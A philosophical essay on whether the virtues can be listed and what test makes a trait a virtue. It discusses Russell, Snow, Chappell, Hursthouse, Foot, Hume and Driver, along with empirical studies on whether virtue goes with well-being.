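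However, Russell's solution produces a finite list only if there are finitely many cardinal virtues, and his test does not establish that. The test can show that one virtue falls under another, as magnificence falls under generosity, but even after we had ranked every such pair, any number of virtues might remain that did not fall under each other. Russell himself says it is far from obvious how to identify the key areas of human life, or how we would know when we had found them all. People plausibly act on a fairly small number of basic kinds of good reason, but this is a guess about human beings that the ranking does not support.

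Nancy Snow rejects the example itself, arguing on The Virtue Blog (2016) that magnificence is a separate virtue. She grants that a magnificent person acts partly from generosity, but thinks he may also need courage, confidence, patience and perseverance. Cicero made magnificence a part of courage, and Aquinas agreed, because a man who spends on this scale has to face losing his property. Russell finds this reason weak, but Snow defends it with two cases. A man who pays for a public play may be humiliated in front of the whole city if rain ruins it. A man who equips a warship for battle has no insurance and will almost certainly lose his money.

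The warship is the better case, since the man who worries about the play is worried mostly about whether he will be applauded. But neither case makes magnificence a further basic virtue. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger needs courage as well as generosity, but nobody concludes that giving kidneys is a basic virtue. If magnificent acts need both generosity and courage, a list that includes both already covers them. Snow's cases do more to complicate Russell's ranking, which places magnificence under only one virtue.

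Snow adds that magnificence can be a vice when a man spends out of envy or self-aggrandisement, and an "impure" virtue when his motives are partly worthy and partly neutral. This makes her main claim harder to accept. If magnificence can be a vice, the word seems to refer to a way of spending money that people can adopt for good or bad reasons. The virtue would then be whatever leads them to spend well, and generosity is still a good candidate for most of that.

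### Finite people and endless virtues

Alfano thinks that Russell's ranking is interesting in its own right but that there was never a problem for it to solve. He calls step 5 "certainly false" and compares it to the claim that a finite body cannot stand in any relation to infinitely many other bodies. If there were infinitely many stars, a pebble would still be at some distance from each of them. Alfano grants that checking somebody against an endless list of virtues might take enormously long, but this difficulty does not support Russell's claim that nobody could *be* virtuous overall.

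Alfano seems to be right about actions. When a man returns a lost wallet, his action is consistent with honesty, magnificence, wit and any number of other virtues, because most of them require nothing of him at that moment. It is less clear that Alfano is right about people. A pebble can be a certain distance from a star without doing anything, but people acquire virtues through practice. If each of infinitely many virtues took even an hour of separate practice, nobody could have them all.

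Alfano could answer that people need not acquire each virtue separately. Someone who learns English can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and someone who learns to care about the truth may be ready to be honest in situations she will never meet. This is a good answer, but it works only because a few general abilities underlie the endless list, which is close to what Russell proposed. So overall virtue is possible even if the list is infinite, contrary to what Russell thought, but only if the list has some underlying structure.

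Russell also holds that virtue ethics cannot explain right action without a finite list of virtues that somebody could write out. Snow disagrees. She points out that many people know Aristotle's virtues without knowing that they are his. For instance, a religious upbringing may have taught them to avoid gluttony, and she thinks such people can be virtuous when they act temperately.

This shows that people can act well without a list, but Russell could accept it. His claim is about what makes an action right, and people can follow rules they can't state, as most speakers do with grammar. A better reply for Snow's side is that we can judge an action by the virtues that bear on it. Suppose a man ends a long relationship by text message. To see what is wrong with this, we need to know about kindness and respect, but not whether magnificence is on the list. An unfinished list would mislead us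 only if the missing virtue mattered in the case at hand. That could happen, and we might not notice, but it is a much smaller problem than being unable to explain right action at all.

### When to add a virtue

Some philosophers are content to leave the list open. Christine Swanton and Heather Battaly are both pluralists about virtue, though in different ways. The chapter *Pluralistic Virtue Ethics* sets out the pluralism Swanton defends. Pluralists think that several features can make a trait a virtue, whereas monists think that a single feature makes every virtue a virtue. For Swanton, these several features are the different bases in her four-part profile.

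A theory with several grounds for virtue can still have a finite list of virtues. Three grounds might support only ten virtues, while a single ground, such as usefulness, might support thousands. But pluralists have no single formula for deriving all the virtues, so they have less reason to expect that anyone could complete the list.

Battaly works largely on intellectual virtues, such as open-mindedness. Tanesini (2025), in *Non-Idealised Virtue Epistemology as Particularist Virtue Theory*, attributes to her a "normative contextualism" about character traits. On such a view, a trait can be a virtue in some settings and not in others. For example, refusing to listen to other opinions is usually a fault, but it may be a virtue in someone surrounded by propaganda.

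If that is right, Russell's step 2 is mistaken in another way. A new situation need not require a new trait, because it may instead change which existing traits are virtues. Even if the set of human traits were fixed, there could still be no single list of virtues for everybody. The difficulty is that we would have to decide how finely to divide settings. If every family and every office counted as a separate setting, we would have countless lists, which would be little better than one endless list.

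Rosalind Hursthouse offers a stricter rule in an essay on environmental ethics. She begins with the standard Aristotelian virtues and adds another only when they fail to capture something of moral importance. Suppose a hiker alone on a mountain tramples a patch of rare flowers for fun. He has wronged no other person and caused no pain, so he does not seem unjust or cruel. If we still think he has acted badly in a way that matters, we should first check whether another existing virtue explains why. Perhaps he lacks humility, and treats the mountain as though it existed for his amusement. If no existing virtue is enough, we have a reason to add one, such as respect for nature.

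This rule requires anyone proposing a new virtue to justify it, which protects well against adding one for every adjective of praise. But it admits more new virtues the more narrowly someone reads the old ones, and none if they stretch the old ones far enough. The rule also favours whatever was on the list to begin with. Magnificence is included because Aristotle listed it, while anyone proposing kindness to animals has to show that it fills a gap. Someone who started from Mencius's four virtues and applied the rule just as carefully might finish with a different list.

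Snow builds on Hursthouse but wants philosophers to look more widely. She calls for an "anthropological turn", in which philosophers study how people live and identify new virtues among the dispositions that develop within a way of life and help people live well in it. She thinks this is urgent because technology is changing how people understand themselves and what is good for them, and gene editing may even change human nature. She argues that a new virtue may begin in one area of life but become general enough to matter in others. In an earlier book, according to *Virtues, Intelligences, and Situations*, she similarly allowed that virtues "might start out by being local".

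Her example is "techcheck", which is roughly the virtue of using phones and other connecting technologies well. The Jesuit theologian Nick Austin objected that this is only a new form of temperance, because it means regulating our appetites so that we use these things in the right measure. He also pointed to an older virtue, *studiositas*, which he found in Aquinas and described as a disciplined attentiveness that monks needed for study and prayer. Monks who struggled to concentrate on their psalms had at least something in common with students distracted by their phones.

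Snow replies that techcheck is a single virtue that applies to many parts of life. That may be so, but temperance also applies to many parts of life. Snow herself holds that courage is one virtue whether a person shows it on a battlefield, during cancer treatment or when facing a bully. If courage can cover all three, temperance can presumably cover both wine and phones.

Her best answer would be that using a phone well involves more than restraint. The man who ends a relationship by text has not used his phone too much. But his fault looks like a lack of respect, so techcheck, like good temper in West's analysis, begins to look like a useful name for the parts of several virtues that deal with one area of life. Shannon Vallor's list of virtues for a technological age includes self-control, care and civility, but nothing specific to devices. A teacher might still find the word "techcheck"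 useful, because students may not realise that temperance applies to their phones.

### Chappell's seven

Sophie Grace Chappell does not think we have to choose between a closed list and no list. Her article *Utrum sit una tantum vera enumeratio virtutum moralium* imitates Aquinas, with sixteen objections, a statement of her own view, and a reply to each objection. She argues that there is at least one correct list of the virtues, and that we already know seven of its items: faith, hope, love, justice, self-control, courage and wisdom.

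Chappell starts by defining virtues of character as dispositions of the will that are "permanently admirable and reliably beneficial" and that always express an attachment to the good. "Reliably" allows for exceptions, since people sometimes die because of their virtues, as Dietrich Bonhoeffer did under the Nazis. She uses "disposition of the will" to mean a habit of choice, which affects both the options a person thinks of and the one she picks. For example, if a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, a good person will look for something to grease him with, and it will not occur to her to look for explosives.

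Chappell then claims that the seven always fit this definition. Each is a single virtue because it responds to one kind of difficulty in life, and more specific traits are "sub-virtues" of one of the seven. She allows that there may be further virtues that fall under none of them, though she would be surprised if anyone discovered one now. She also allows that another culture might divide good character differently and still be right, so there may be several correct lists, at least one of which includes the seven.

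The first objection she considers is that nobody can count the virtues without a rule for telling them apart, and there is no single correct rule. She replies that this would rule out a *uniquely* correct list but not a correct one. She adds that we can tell virtues apart by the difficulties that every rational being has to face, since the difficulties that call for courage differ from those that call for temperance. The first part of this reply is sound. The second works well for virtues as different as courage and temperance, but it helps less with similar ones such as justice and gratitude.

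Another objection is that people can put any of these traits to bad use. A soldier can be brave in a bad cause, and a burglar can show temperance by ignoring every treasure except the one he came for. Chappell replies that such actions have the outward form of virtue, and much of its inner structure, but lack virtue's love of the good. This follows from her definition of virtue, which includes love of the good. But that definition makes the seven harder to recognise in practice, since two soldiers may face the same guns with the same steadiness while only one of them has courage in the full sense.

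She considers several objections that there is only one virtue, and for one of them she cites John Lennon, who held that love is all you need. She answers that love of the good is present in every virtue, but that one thing can still have parts, as a face does.

The objection most relevant to the length of the list is that different traits would have been good for us if we had been built differently, so perhaps all our virtues are merely convenient for creatures like us. Chappell replies that the principal virtues would be the same for any rational being. She can imagine a life without pain, in which nobody needed to be able to endure it, but not a life without any scope for courage. She can therefore keep the main list short by excluding traits such as techcheck, since there could be rational beings without phones. But the same test may exclude too much. Chappell makes this argument only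 for courage, and a rational being with no bodily appetites would seem to have little use for temperance, at least as Aristotle and Aquinas understood it.

The strength of Chappell's conclusion depends on what makes a list "correct". If every item on it only has to be a virtue, then "justice" alone would be a correct list, and the claim that one exists is not very interesting. If the list must also be complete, the claim is much stronger, but she has given only part of the list. Her case for the seven is also uneven. Many people who accept her definition would agree that justice and courage are virtues, but fewer would agree that faith is always admirable and beneficial, and she does not argue for it separately. A reader without her religious beliefs could accept her general approach and still count only four or five virtues.

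### New virtues and a canonical list

An open list of virtues raises an extra difficulty for Christian theologians, who inherit the same seven virtues and also believe that Jesus was perfectly virtuous. Jennifer Herdt, in *The Virtues*, a short statement for the Global Faculty Initiative, wrote that there is no exhaustive list, and that wherever people face a distinct challenge to feeling, judging and responding well, we can identify a virtue that meets it. Oliver O'Donovan, in *If New Virtues Can Arise, How Is Any List Canonical?*, agreed with her, and took her reason to be that history keeps producing new challenges. But he asked how the traditional lists could then have any special authority. He thought it too weak to claim that Christ had *some* possible virtues and too strong to claim that he had *all* possible ones.

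O'Donovan also imagined somebody proposing a new set of virtues to meet new challenges, "smartness, savviness and an eye to the long game". He thought that we could criticise such a list only if virtue has some permanent shape that the list fails to match, and that otherwise the virtues would be no more than what a particular culture happens to value.

In the longer version of *The Virtues*, Herdt distinguishes two kinds of challenge that virtues meet. Some challenges come from our surroundings, and these vary. For example, some people consider constancy a distinctively modern virtue because modern life divides us among so many separate social worlds. Other challenges come from within human agency, from our passions, will and practical reasoning. These arise everywhere, and the four cardinal virtues meet them. On Herdt's account, Christ's perfection consisted in responding perfectly to every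 situation he actually encountered, not in having every virtue on a complete list.

The point about Christ also helps with Russell's problem, even for readers who are not Christian. If being virtuous overall means responding well to whatever one meets, then nobody has to satisfy an infinite list, and the woman from 1980 is no less virtuous for never having owned a mobile phone. The distinction between inner and outer challenges gives a reason for treating some virtues as permanent, but it relies on a particular division of the mind and so has the same weakness as Aquinas's derivation.

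It is less clear that Herdt can keep savviness off the list. Other people's cunning is a challenge, and savviness meets it. She could say that savviness is a skill and not a virtue because a criminal can use it too, as she says about grit. But O'Donovan, in *The Place of Virtue Theory in Christian Ethics*, doubts that this separates skills from virtues, since he thinks people can misuse any virtue that they do not combine properly with the others. He recalls the parable in which a savvy but dishonest steward prepares for life after losing his job by cheating his master to win friends, and the master commends him for prudence.

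In a postscript, Herdt shows how easily her rule produces new virtues. Bafflement is not normally a virtue, she says, but someone could have a settled disposition to be baffled in ways that improve her actions and character, and this would be "virtuous bafflement". A good philosophy student may well have something like it. But one could say the same of almost any response a person can have well or badly, which would make the list of virtues as long as the one Plutarch mocked.

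In his later essay, O'Donovan suggests a different way for a list to have authority. He notes that the lists in the New Testament letters all differ, but says that they are "not shapeless", because love always comes first or last. Love does come first in Galatians and last in 2 Peter, but it is fourth of six in 1 Timothy 6:11. Still, Paul singles out faith, hope and love in 1 Corinthians as the things that remain, and O'Donovan treats these three as "focal" virtues that have to accompany all the others. He regards Plato's four as focal in a similar way.

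A list of focal virtues can be canonical without being complete. We may keep adding new virtues, and we would judge each one by whether it can work together with the focal ones. Savviness, for example, might be acceptable only in someone who also had love and justice. Paul puts love at the centre because it lasts into eternity, so a philosopher who does not believe in eternity would need another reason to choose it.

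## Testing traits by human nature and flourishing

A philosopher who wants a reason that does not depend on eternity can look to human nature. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Hursthouse defines a virtue as a character trait that a human being needs in order to flourish. This gives her an admission test, a standard for deciding whether a trait is a virtue. The test is attractive because people from any tradition could use it. An Athenian who admires pride and a monk who admires humility are members of the same species, and facts about that species might show which of them is right.

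Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, find two main claims in Hursthouse's definition of virtue: that the virtues benefit the person who has them, and that they make her a good human being. Hursthouse thinks the two are connected, but someone could accept either without the other. For example, a soldier who dies defending a bridge may be a good human being without benefiting from being one. Arguments from human nature rely mostly on the idea of a good human being, which goes back to Aristotle.

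### From Aristotle to natural goodness

In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a good flute-player is one who plays well, because playing is what flute-players do. If human beings as such also have a characteristic activity, or *function*, then a good human being performs it well. Aristotle looks for an activity unique to humans. He rules out growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share, and settles on a life guided by reason. He concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue.

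Bernard Williams objected that an activity isn't good just because it is distinctively human, since humans are also the only animals that despoil their environment or kill things for fun. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, he also thought that developing one's powers of reason might conflict with developing ethically. Aristotle's argument doesn't identify any particular virtues, and a careful swindler uses reason too. John McDowell thinks Aristotle knew this and never expected the argument to settle most disputes about how people should live.

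Philippa Foot started with plants and animals instead. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she adopted Peter Geach's observation that "good" works like "large". An animal that is large for a mouse may be small for a rat, and we cannot tell whether roots are good without knowing what plant they belong to and how it lives. Andreou (2006) explains in *Getting On in a Varied World* how Foot derives a standard from this. A field guide may state that bobcats have four legs. This describes how bobcats live rather than giving a statistic about all or most of them, and by that description a bobcat with three legs is defective. For Foot, such descriptions concern what a feature now contributes to survival and reproduction, whatever it originally evolved to do.

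Foot applies the same reasoning to the human will. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt is defective. Humans depend on each other too. She thinks that our species needs virtues, and that injustice is a defect in a person's will much as short sight is a defect in the eyes.

Foot's best-known example concerns a promise. As the website Moral Apologetics retells it, an anthropologist promised a man in Malaya never to photograph him, and later had the chance to take a valuable picture of him without getting caught. Foot thought that taking it would still have been a defect, even though it would have done no harm. People invented promises so that they could rely on each other, and the obligation a promise creates does not lapse just because breaking it would be harmless. In *Aristotelian Necessity*, Vogler (2020) traces this way of thinking to Elizabeth Anscombe,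 who asked what human life in general needs. Her answer about promising was that we need some way of getting each other to do things.

The example is well chosen because a victim's suffering can't explain what is wrong with taking the photograph. But showing that human beings need promising does not show that this man needs to keep this promise. Andreou notes that people as a group may need justice while an individual does very well without it. Foot answers that a reasonable will is the same thing as a naturally good one, so the man who breaks his promise reasons badly even if he gains by it. Someone who doubts that acting justly is always reasonable will also doubt this answer.

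### Hursthouse's four ends

Hursthouse develops Foot's outline into a test that a person could try to apply. Settegast's *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* traces how her account adds aspects to evaluate, and ends for those aspects to serve, as it moves up the scale of living things.

| Living thing | Aspects evaluated | Ends they should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Parts, and processes such as growth | The individual's survival; the continuance of the species |
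| Simpler animals | Also actions, and emotions and desires | Also characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain |
| Social animals | The same four | Also the good functioning of the group |
| Human beings | Actions done for reasons, emotions and desires, and some actions from inclination | The same four ends, pursued in a rational way |

An animal's traits have to serve these ends together, so a wolf that lived longest by abandoning its pack would not be a good wolf. Hursthouse concludes that reason does not give human beings a fifth end, such as contemplation or preparing the soul for an afterlife. She drops bodily health from the evaluation, because weak lungs do not make a man ethically worse.

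Reason makes another, larger difference. Wolves live in much the same way everywhere, but people live in countless ways and can ask whether to change them. Hursthouse therefore describes our characteristic way of living as "a rational way", which means any way that we can "rightly see as good". She doesn't base this on what most humans do, and she accepts that very few may live this way.

Generosity does well on this test. Suppose a woman in a farming village lends her tools, shares food after a bad harvest and sits up with a neighbour's sick child. The village functions better with people like her, and children need years of unpaid care from adults. She enjoys giving, and she has friends. Her own survival is the least certain of the four, since she may give away grain she later needs. But neighbours she has helped are likely to help her, and she can use practical wisdom to judge when to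 stop giving.

Ruthlessness is a harder case. A ruthless person here means someone who never lets harm to other people hold him back from getting what he wants. Andreou quotes Hursthouse's argument against traits of this kind. If good human beings were those who seized whatever they wanted, unrestrained by law or morality, then a community of them would have no law and no moral training, and its babies would die of neglect. This argument rules out being ruthless to everyone.

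But most ruthless people are selective about whom they harm. A chieftain might be gentle with his children and loyal to his clan, yet raid the next valley every autumn without remorse. His clan eats well, has plenty of children, enjoys its feasts and works together smoothly, so he seems to serve all four ends. Settegast mentions a similar objection by Christopher Gowans, that the four ends do not give us a reason to care about every human being. Moral Apologetics' summary of John Hare's *God's Command* makes the broader point that some dispositions to pursue these ends are good and others are not, and that we cannot tell which from the ends alone.

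Hursthouse can answer that the chieftain must live in a way he can *rightly* see as good, and that nobody can rightly see raiding as good. That answer excludes him, but it relies on the word "rightly" rather than on the four ends, and his admirers will say that he is right to see raiding as good.

### What biology can support

Williams thought a standard drawn from nature would be a standard of animal health. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he described a man who is horrible but not at all miserable, and who flourishes by the standard of "the bright eye and the gleaming coat". The chieftain could be such a man, and a doctor would find him healthy.

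Copp and Sobel doubt that biology leads to Hursthouse's four ends. An evolutionary biologist is likely to say that an animal functions well when it maximises its genetic contribution to later generations, which may mean favouring close relatives over the rest of the species. A naturalist who studies parrots might take the birds in their historical habitat as her standard, even if such birds do badly elsewhere. A vet who cared only about her patient would disapprove of a bird that risks its life by giving an alarm call, while Hursthouse would approve because the call protects the flock. None of these people has made a scientific mistake, so Hursthouse needs a further reason for choosing her ends. If her reason is that they fit our moral beliefs best, the comparison with animals may help explain those beliefs but cannot support them against someone who disagrees.

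They also ask why we should judge people as members of a *species*, since people are also mammals and rational agents. Settegast replies with John Lemos's argument that wider kinds take their standards from narrower ones, as a good piece of furniture must first be a good chair or a good table. Hursthouse thinks the idea of a self-conscious being is too thin to provide any standards. These replies explain why the species is a convenient source of standards, but they do not show why someone who would rather be a good rational agent should care about being a good human.

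Andreou's objection is more damaging, because it applies even if nature does set standards for each species. She argues that a species can have more than one healthy form. One kind of moth, for example, hatches two broods a year. The spring caterpillars eat oak flowers and grow to look like them, while the summer caterpillars eat leaves and grow to look like twigs. Neither form is defective. Andreou then imagines a two-legged mammal that grows up just or unjust depending on cues in infancy, with each character suited to the circumstances that produced it. If humans are like this, an unjust person may be as healthy a member of the species as a just one.

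A healthy mother bird may also drive a predator from her nest but stand by while an older chick kills the youngest, because trying to rear every chick does not necessarily mean rearing the most. Andreou draws here on Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who argues that in some conditions natural selection has favoured even the killing of infants of one sex by human mothers. Andreou uses infanticide to show that what is sound by nature's standard can be morally terrible.

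Foot could fairly ask what unjust people contribute that just people could not, since the moths do not prove that human injustice has a useful function. But she argues that injustice is a defect because humans need justice, and Andreou is right that this does not follow, since a species might need both just and unjust members. If humans do, ruthlessness would pass the test as a healthy variety of human character, or at least the test would give no reason to exclude it.

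### Flourishing as an ethical idea

Defenders of the test think its critics misunderstand its purpose. Hursthouse (2012), in *Human Nature and Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, denies that Foot was trying to derive ethics from biology or to give virtue ethics a foundation outside itself. Flourishing is already an ethical idea, so a doctor could not settle whether the chieftain flourishes. Facts still matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because what counts as flourishing for humans or elephants depends partly on what they are like. Humans, like elephants but unlike polar bears, are social animals, so an account of human flourishing that left out other people would be wrong.

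McDowell goes further than Hursthouse in separating ethics from nature. He imagines a wolf that acquires the power to reason and asks why it should join the hunt. The fact that wolves hunt in packs does not answer its question. Human beings can step back from their nature in the same way, so McDowell thinks we can defend the virtues only from within the ethical outlook that our upbringing gave us. He has also argued that a virtuous person sees whatever she gives up for virtue as "no loss at all". Hursthouse accepts his view about how the virtues can be justified but not this last claim, since she admits that people can lose some of their flourishing by being virtuous.

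Testing our ethical beliefs only against our other ethical beliefs may seem circular. Hursthouse answers with Otto Neurath's image of sailors who rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one plank at a time while standing on the others. In the case of honesty, she thinks that lies destroy the trust on which friendship depends, that they usually come out, and that an honest person does not have to watch her words. An immoralist replies that most people are easy to fool and that true friendship is a myth. They can argue about each of these beliefs, and the immoralist might change his mind about friendship after making a friend. Hursthouse's account of how people revise their views is reasonable, and it does not require them to start from biology.

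Williams had another objection, which this reply does not answer. He thought that evolution had put human beings together by chance, out of powers and instincts that serve no common purpose, so he saw no reason to expect any way of life to satisfy them all. The four ends might conflict. Hursthouse answers that history cannot prove that they do, because we read history in the light of our ethical beliefs. She adds that people who deliberate about how to live already assume that living well is possible. McPherson (2015), in *Cosmic Outlooks and Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, finds this answer insufficient and argues that we need a better account of what is noblest in us. Hursthouse's answer does seem to prove too little. A woman who has to choose between her work and a large family can deliberate while believing that she will lose something important either way.

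Treating flourishing as an ethical idea keeps biology from dictating the test's results, but it also makes the test less able to settle disputes. Peter Singer, for example, recommends a benevolence that gives the interests of other species the same weight as our own. Hursthouse tentatively suggests that this is not a virtue, because it would probably serve the continuance of our species and the good of our social group less well than ordinary benevolence does. Copp and Sobel argue that if this is a good reason to reject Singer's benevolence, then nature does determine how we should live, which Hursthouse had denied. If it is not a good reason, they argue, then Singer's benevolence may be a virtue, and the four ends have not settled the question.

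Settegast tries to avoid this dilemma by treating the four ends as part of what makes ethical argument intelligible at all, rather than as a procedure for testing beliefs one by one. We would hardly understand someone who called a trait a virtue while granting that it shortened lives, left children uncared for, gave nobody any joy and wrecked every community that had it. That is plausible, but Singer's followers can understand the four ends as well as anybody and still think that a calf's pain matters too.

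So the test can exclude a few traits that no community could live with, and it can help people identify which facts are relevant to their dispute. It is less useful for pride and humility. Athens and medieval Christendom both lasted for centuries, and people in both raised children and enjoyed pleasures, so the four ends alone do not favour either trait. Levy (2009) goes further about Foot's version, concluding that natural goodness cannot defend a more or less traditional set of virtues.

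### Whether virtue benefits its possessor

The claim that virtue is good for the virtuous person looks easier to check. Hursthouse accepts that it has exceptions. Courage can get people maimed, and some Nazis escaped to South America with their loot and no guilty conscience. She compares virtue to not smoking, which doctors rightly recommend to everyone even though it neither guarantees health nor is strictly necessary for it. She also says that good parents bring up their children to be virtuous for the children's own sake.

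Copp and Sobel agree that a person with no virtues at all would probably live badly, if only because she would have no real friends. But they doubt that more virtue is always better. A loving parent whose daughter wants to leave college to do social work in a dangerous place may well advise her to be a little more selfish. In a slave-owning society, a privileged man who goes along with slavery may have a long and enjoyable life, while one who speaks out may lose everything. Traits that help people resist oppression can harm the people who have them in the same way. Hursthouse can reply that these cases are exceptions to a rule that holds for the most part, just as not smoking would still be good for people as a rule even if a tyrant imprisoned non-smokers. But a person who can see that her own case is an exception has no self-interested reason to follow the rule.

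In *Is Virtue Good for You?*, Prinzing, Balkaya-Ince and Melton (2025) tested whether virtue goes with well-being, using compassion, patience and self-control, three virtues that are not obviously enjoyable. They registered their plans in advance and ran two studies, with 1,218 participants and 43,164 observations in all. One study used experience sampling, asking adolescents about their lives at intervals as they went along. The other asked American adults to reconstruct their day afterwards. In *Aristotle was right* (2026), written for a general audience, Prinzing sets Aristotle's view against that of Hobbes and Nietzsche, who thought that virtue benefits only other people.

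Both studies compared people with each other and with themselves at different times. Among the adolescents, *Is Virtue Good for You?* reports consistently positive links between virtue and well-being. Among the adults, virtue went with greater *eudaimonic* well-being, which psychologists usually understand as a sense of meaning or purpose, but its links with pleasant and unpleasant feelings were more complicated. The situations that called for these virtues were themselves unpleasant, and exercising the virtues seemed to help people cope.

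Because this design compares each person with herself, the link cannot be due only to patient people being richer or healthier than impatient ones. However, the design does not show which way the influence runs, because a good mood may make it easier to be patient. People who feel that their lives are going well may also overrate their own patience.

Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025), in *Are moral people happier?*, avoided the problem of self-flattery by asking other people about each participant's character. In two samples of American undergraduates, of 221 and 286, friends and others close to the students rated their moral character, and the students rated their own well-being. Another study involved 711 Chinese employees. In the final study, described in Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?*, participants each named two of the most moral people they knew, two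 of the least moral and two who were about average, and the researchers invited the people named to rate their own well-being. In all of these studies, people whom others considered more moral were happier. But cheerful people may more easily get a reputation for kindness. Experiments deal with that problem better, and Prinzing, in an article carried by GOOD, says that encouraging people to practise kindness has increased their well-being.

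Together, these findings are good evidence against the view that virtue usually makes people worse off. They fit Hursthouse's comparison with smoking, although they cover only a few populations, and Jesse Prinz has argued that cultures differ in what they count as happiness. The findings are less helpful for deciding which traits are virtues, because the psychologists decided that compassion and honesty were virtues before they measured anyone's well-being, just as researchers know who smokes before they measure anyone's health. To use well-being to decide which traits are virtues, they would also have to measure disputed traits, including the selfishness, detachment and caution that Copp and Sobel suspect may also benefit the people who have them.

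Suppose somebody did this for the chieftain's selective ruthlessness and found that people who had it were happier and felt their lives had more meaning. Very few virtue ethicists would add it to their lists. Most would say such people were content but not flourishing, and on Hursthouse's and McDowell's understanding of flourishing, they would be entitled to say so. But then they could not count the happiness of compassionate people as proof that compassion is a virtue.

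## Testing traits by usefulness, good attitudes and admiration

A philosopher who wants happiness to count as evidence can use a simpler test for whether a trait is a virtue. In the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that personal merit consists entirely of mental qualities that are useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to other people. He thought this so obvious that he was surprised anybody still had to prove it.

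### Hume's catalogue

Hume imagines four people talking about a man's new son-in-law, Cleanthes. One praises his honour and humanity, which are useful to everyone who deals with him. Another praises his hard work at the law, which will be useful to Cleanthes himself. A third has met him at a party and found him witty, which is agreeable to others, and a fourth knows that he stays cheerful through misfortunes, which is agreeable to Cleanthes himself. Hume claims that in ordinary life nobody praises a person on any other ground.

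Many traits pass this test. Justice and chastity pass because they are useful to society. Industry and frugality pass because they are useful to the person who has them, and wit passes because it makes someone good company. Hume says many pages would not hold all the qualities of the same kind as industry. The number of traits does not threaten his idea of a good person as it threatened Daniel Russell's, because Hume thinks that when we call a man virtuous we are mainly thinking of his social qualities.

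The test also counts eloquence and a quick understanding as virtues, though most people would call them talents. In *Of some Verbal Disputes*, an appendix to the same book, Hume answers that the difference between virtues and talents is "merely verbal", and that nobody has managed to say what it is. Requiring virtues to be voluntary would exclude courage and patience, which depend little on our choice. Defining virtues as qualities of the heart, which we exercise with feeling, would exclude industry and frugality. Hume suspects that modern philosophers care so much about what is voluntary because theology taught them to treat morality as a legal code with rewards and punishments.

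The boundary between virtues and talents can still matter, although Hume is right that it is untidy and that people can be as ashamed of their stupidity as of their cowardice. We can ask a dishonest man to give back what he took and resent him if he refuses, but nobody sensible resents a slow man for missing a joke. The boundary matters especially to Hursthouse because she turns each virtue into a rule. Anyone can try to do what is honest, but "do what is quick-witted" is useless advice to people who are not. Hume could accept a longer list because he was explaining what people praise.

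Hume also uses the test to remove traits from the list. He names celibacy, fasting, penance, mortification, self-denial, humility, silence and solitude, and calls them "monkish virtues". He argues that they do not make a man richer, more useful to society, better company or better able to enjoy himself, and that they "sour the temper", so he moves them to the catalogue of vices. Two of them, humility and silence, are on Franklin's list, although Franklin recommended silence to avoid trifling conversation, not to live like a monk.

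A monk could accept Hume's test but reject this result. He might find solitude agreeable, and he believes fasting is the most useful thing he can do because it brings him closer to God. Davie (1999) argues in *Hume on Monkish Virtues* that Hume's test does not justify rejecting these traits if we apply it without prejudice. *Hume's Remarks About "Monkish Virtues"* describes a similar dispute between Lottenbach and King. Lottenbach apparently thinks Hume's theory supports defenders of the monkish virtues equally well, while King thinks it supports Hume's own verdict once we add Hume's picture of common life.

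King's approach fits Hume's text. Hume says that a person who calls someone "vicious", and not just "my enemy", has to set aside his private situation and judge from a point of view he shares with everybody. From that point of view, the monk's enjoyment of solitude counts for little if his village gets no help from him. But Hume also requires people to judge "without the delusive glosses of superstition and false religion", which excludes the monk's main evidence from the start. If fasting did save souls, it would be extremely useful. Even without religion, the verdict is uncertain, since a celibate nun may have more time to nurse the sick than a mother of six. Davie seems to be right that the formula alone does not condemn these traits.

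Hume himself briefly doubted his theory. He remarked that people had measured the earth and explained the tides but still disagreed about the foundation of morals, and he suspected that everyone would have accepted such an obvious theory long ago if it were true.

### Driver's virtues without good motives

Hume says that if strong drink did no more harm than water, there would be nothing wrong with drinking any amount of it. Julia Driver built a theory of virtue on this kind of reasoning. *Uneasy virtue* (Driver, 2001) defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces more good than bad in the actual world. The word "systematically" rules out traits that do good only by a lucky accident. It also means that a single failure does not disqualify a trait, so a generous man whose gift happens to ruin somebody still has a virtue. Driver takes "good" to mean roughly the flourishing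 of people who live together, though she leaves the details open.

Driver's definition does not require good motives or accurate beliefs. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but his sympathy for Jim prevents him. Driver counts that sympathy as a virtue even though Huck thinks he is doing wrong. She defends modesty in a similar way, along with what she calls the blind charity of Jane Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, who thinks well of everybody in spite of the evidence. Jane's sister Elizabeth judges people more accurately, and Driver counts that as a virtue too. If she is right, nobody could have every virtue, because nobody could be like Jane and Elizabeth at once.

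Driver invents a species, the Mutors, to show that even bad intentions are compatible with virtue. Mutor children live 50 per cent longer if somebody beats them severely when they are exactly 5.57 years old. No Mutor can bring himself to do this unless he takes intense pleasure in it. Some Mutors do take pleasure in it, but they want to beat children only at that exact age, and they do not care that it helps the children. Other Mutors bring their children to them. Driver concludes that the beaters' trait is a virtue.

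Most people find this hard to believe. Driver explains that we are used to human beings, whose cruelty is never so precise, so we suspect that a man who enjoys beating children of one age will hurt others too. She also compares the beaters to a doctor who vaccinates children skilfully because he wants the fee. The parents do not mind his motives and choose him over a kinder doctor who hesitates and prolongs the pain.

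Hartman (2015), in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*, replies that the comparison does not help, because the doctor's selfish skill is no more a moral virtue than the beaters' trait is. He also draws on Driver's own example of someone who smells so good that quarrels end whenever he enters a room. Driver denies that this is a moral virtue because it isn't a trait of mind. So she already accepts that a trait can be good for society without being a moral virtue, and Hartman thinks bad intentions should disqualify a trait as well. He then imagines two people who are alike except that one is benevolent and the other is a beater. If their traits do equal good, Driver would have to say that neither person is morally better.

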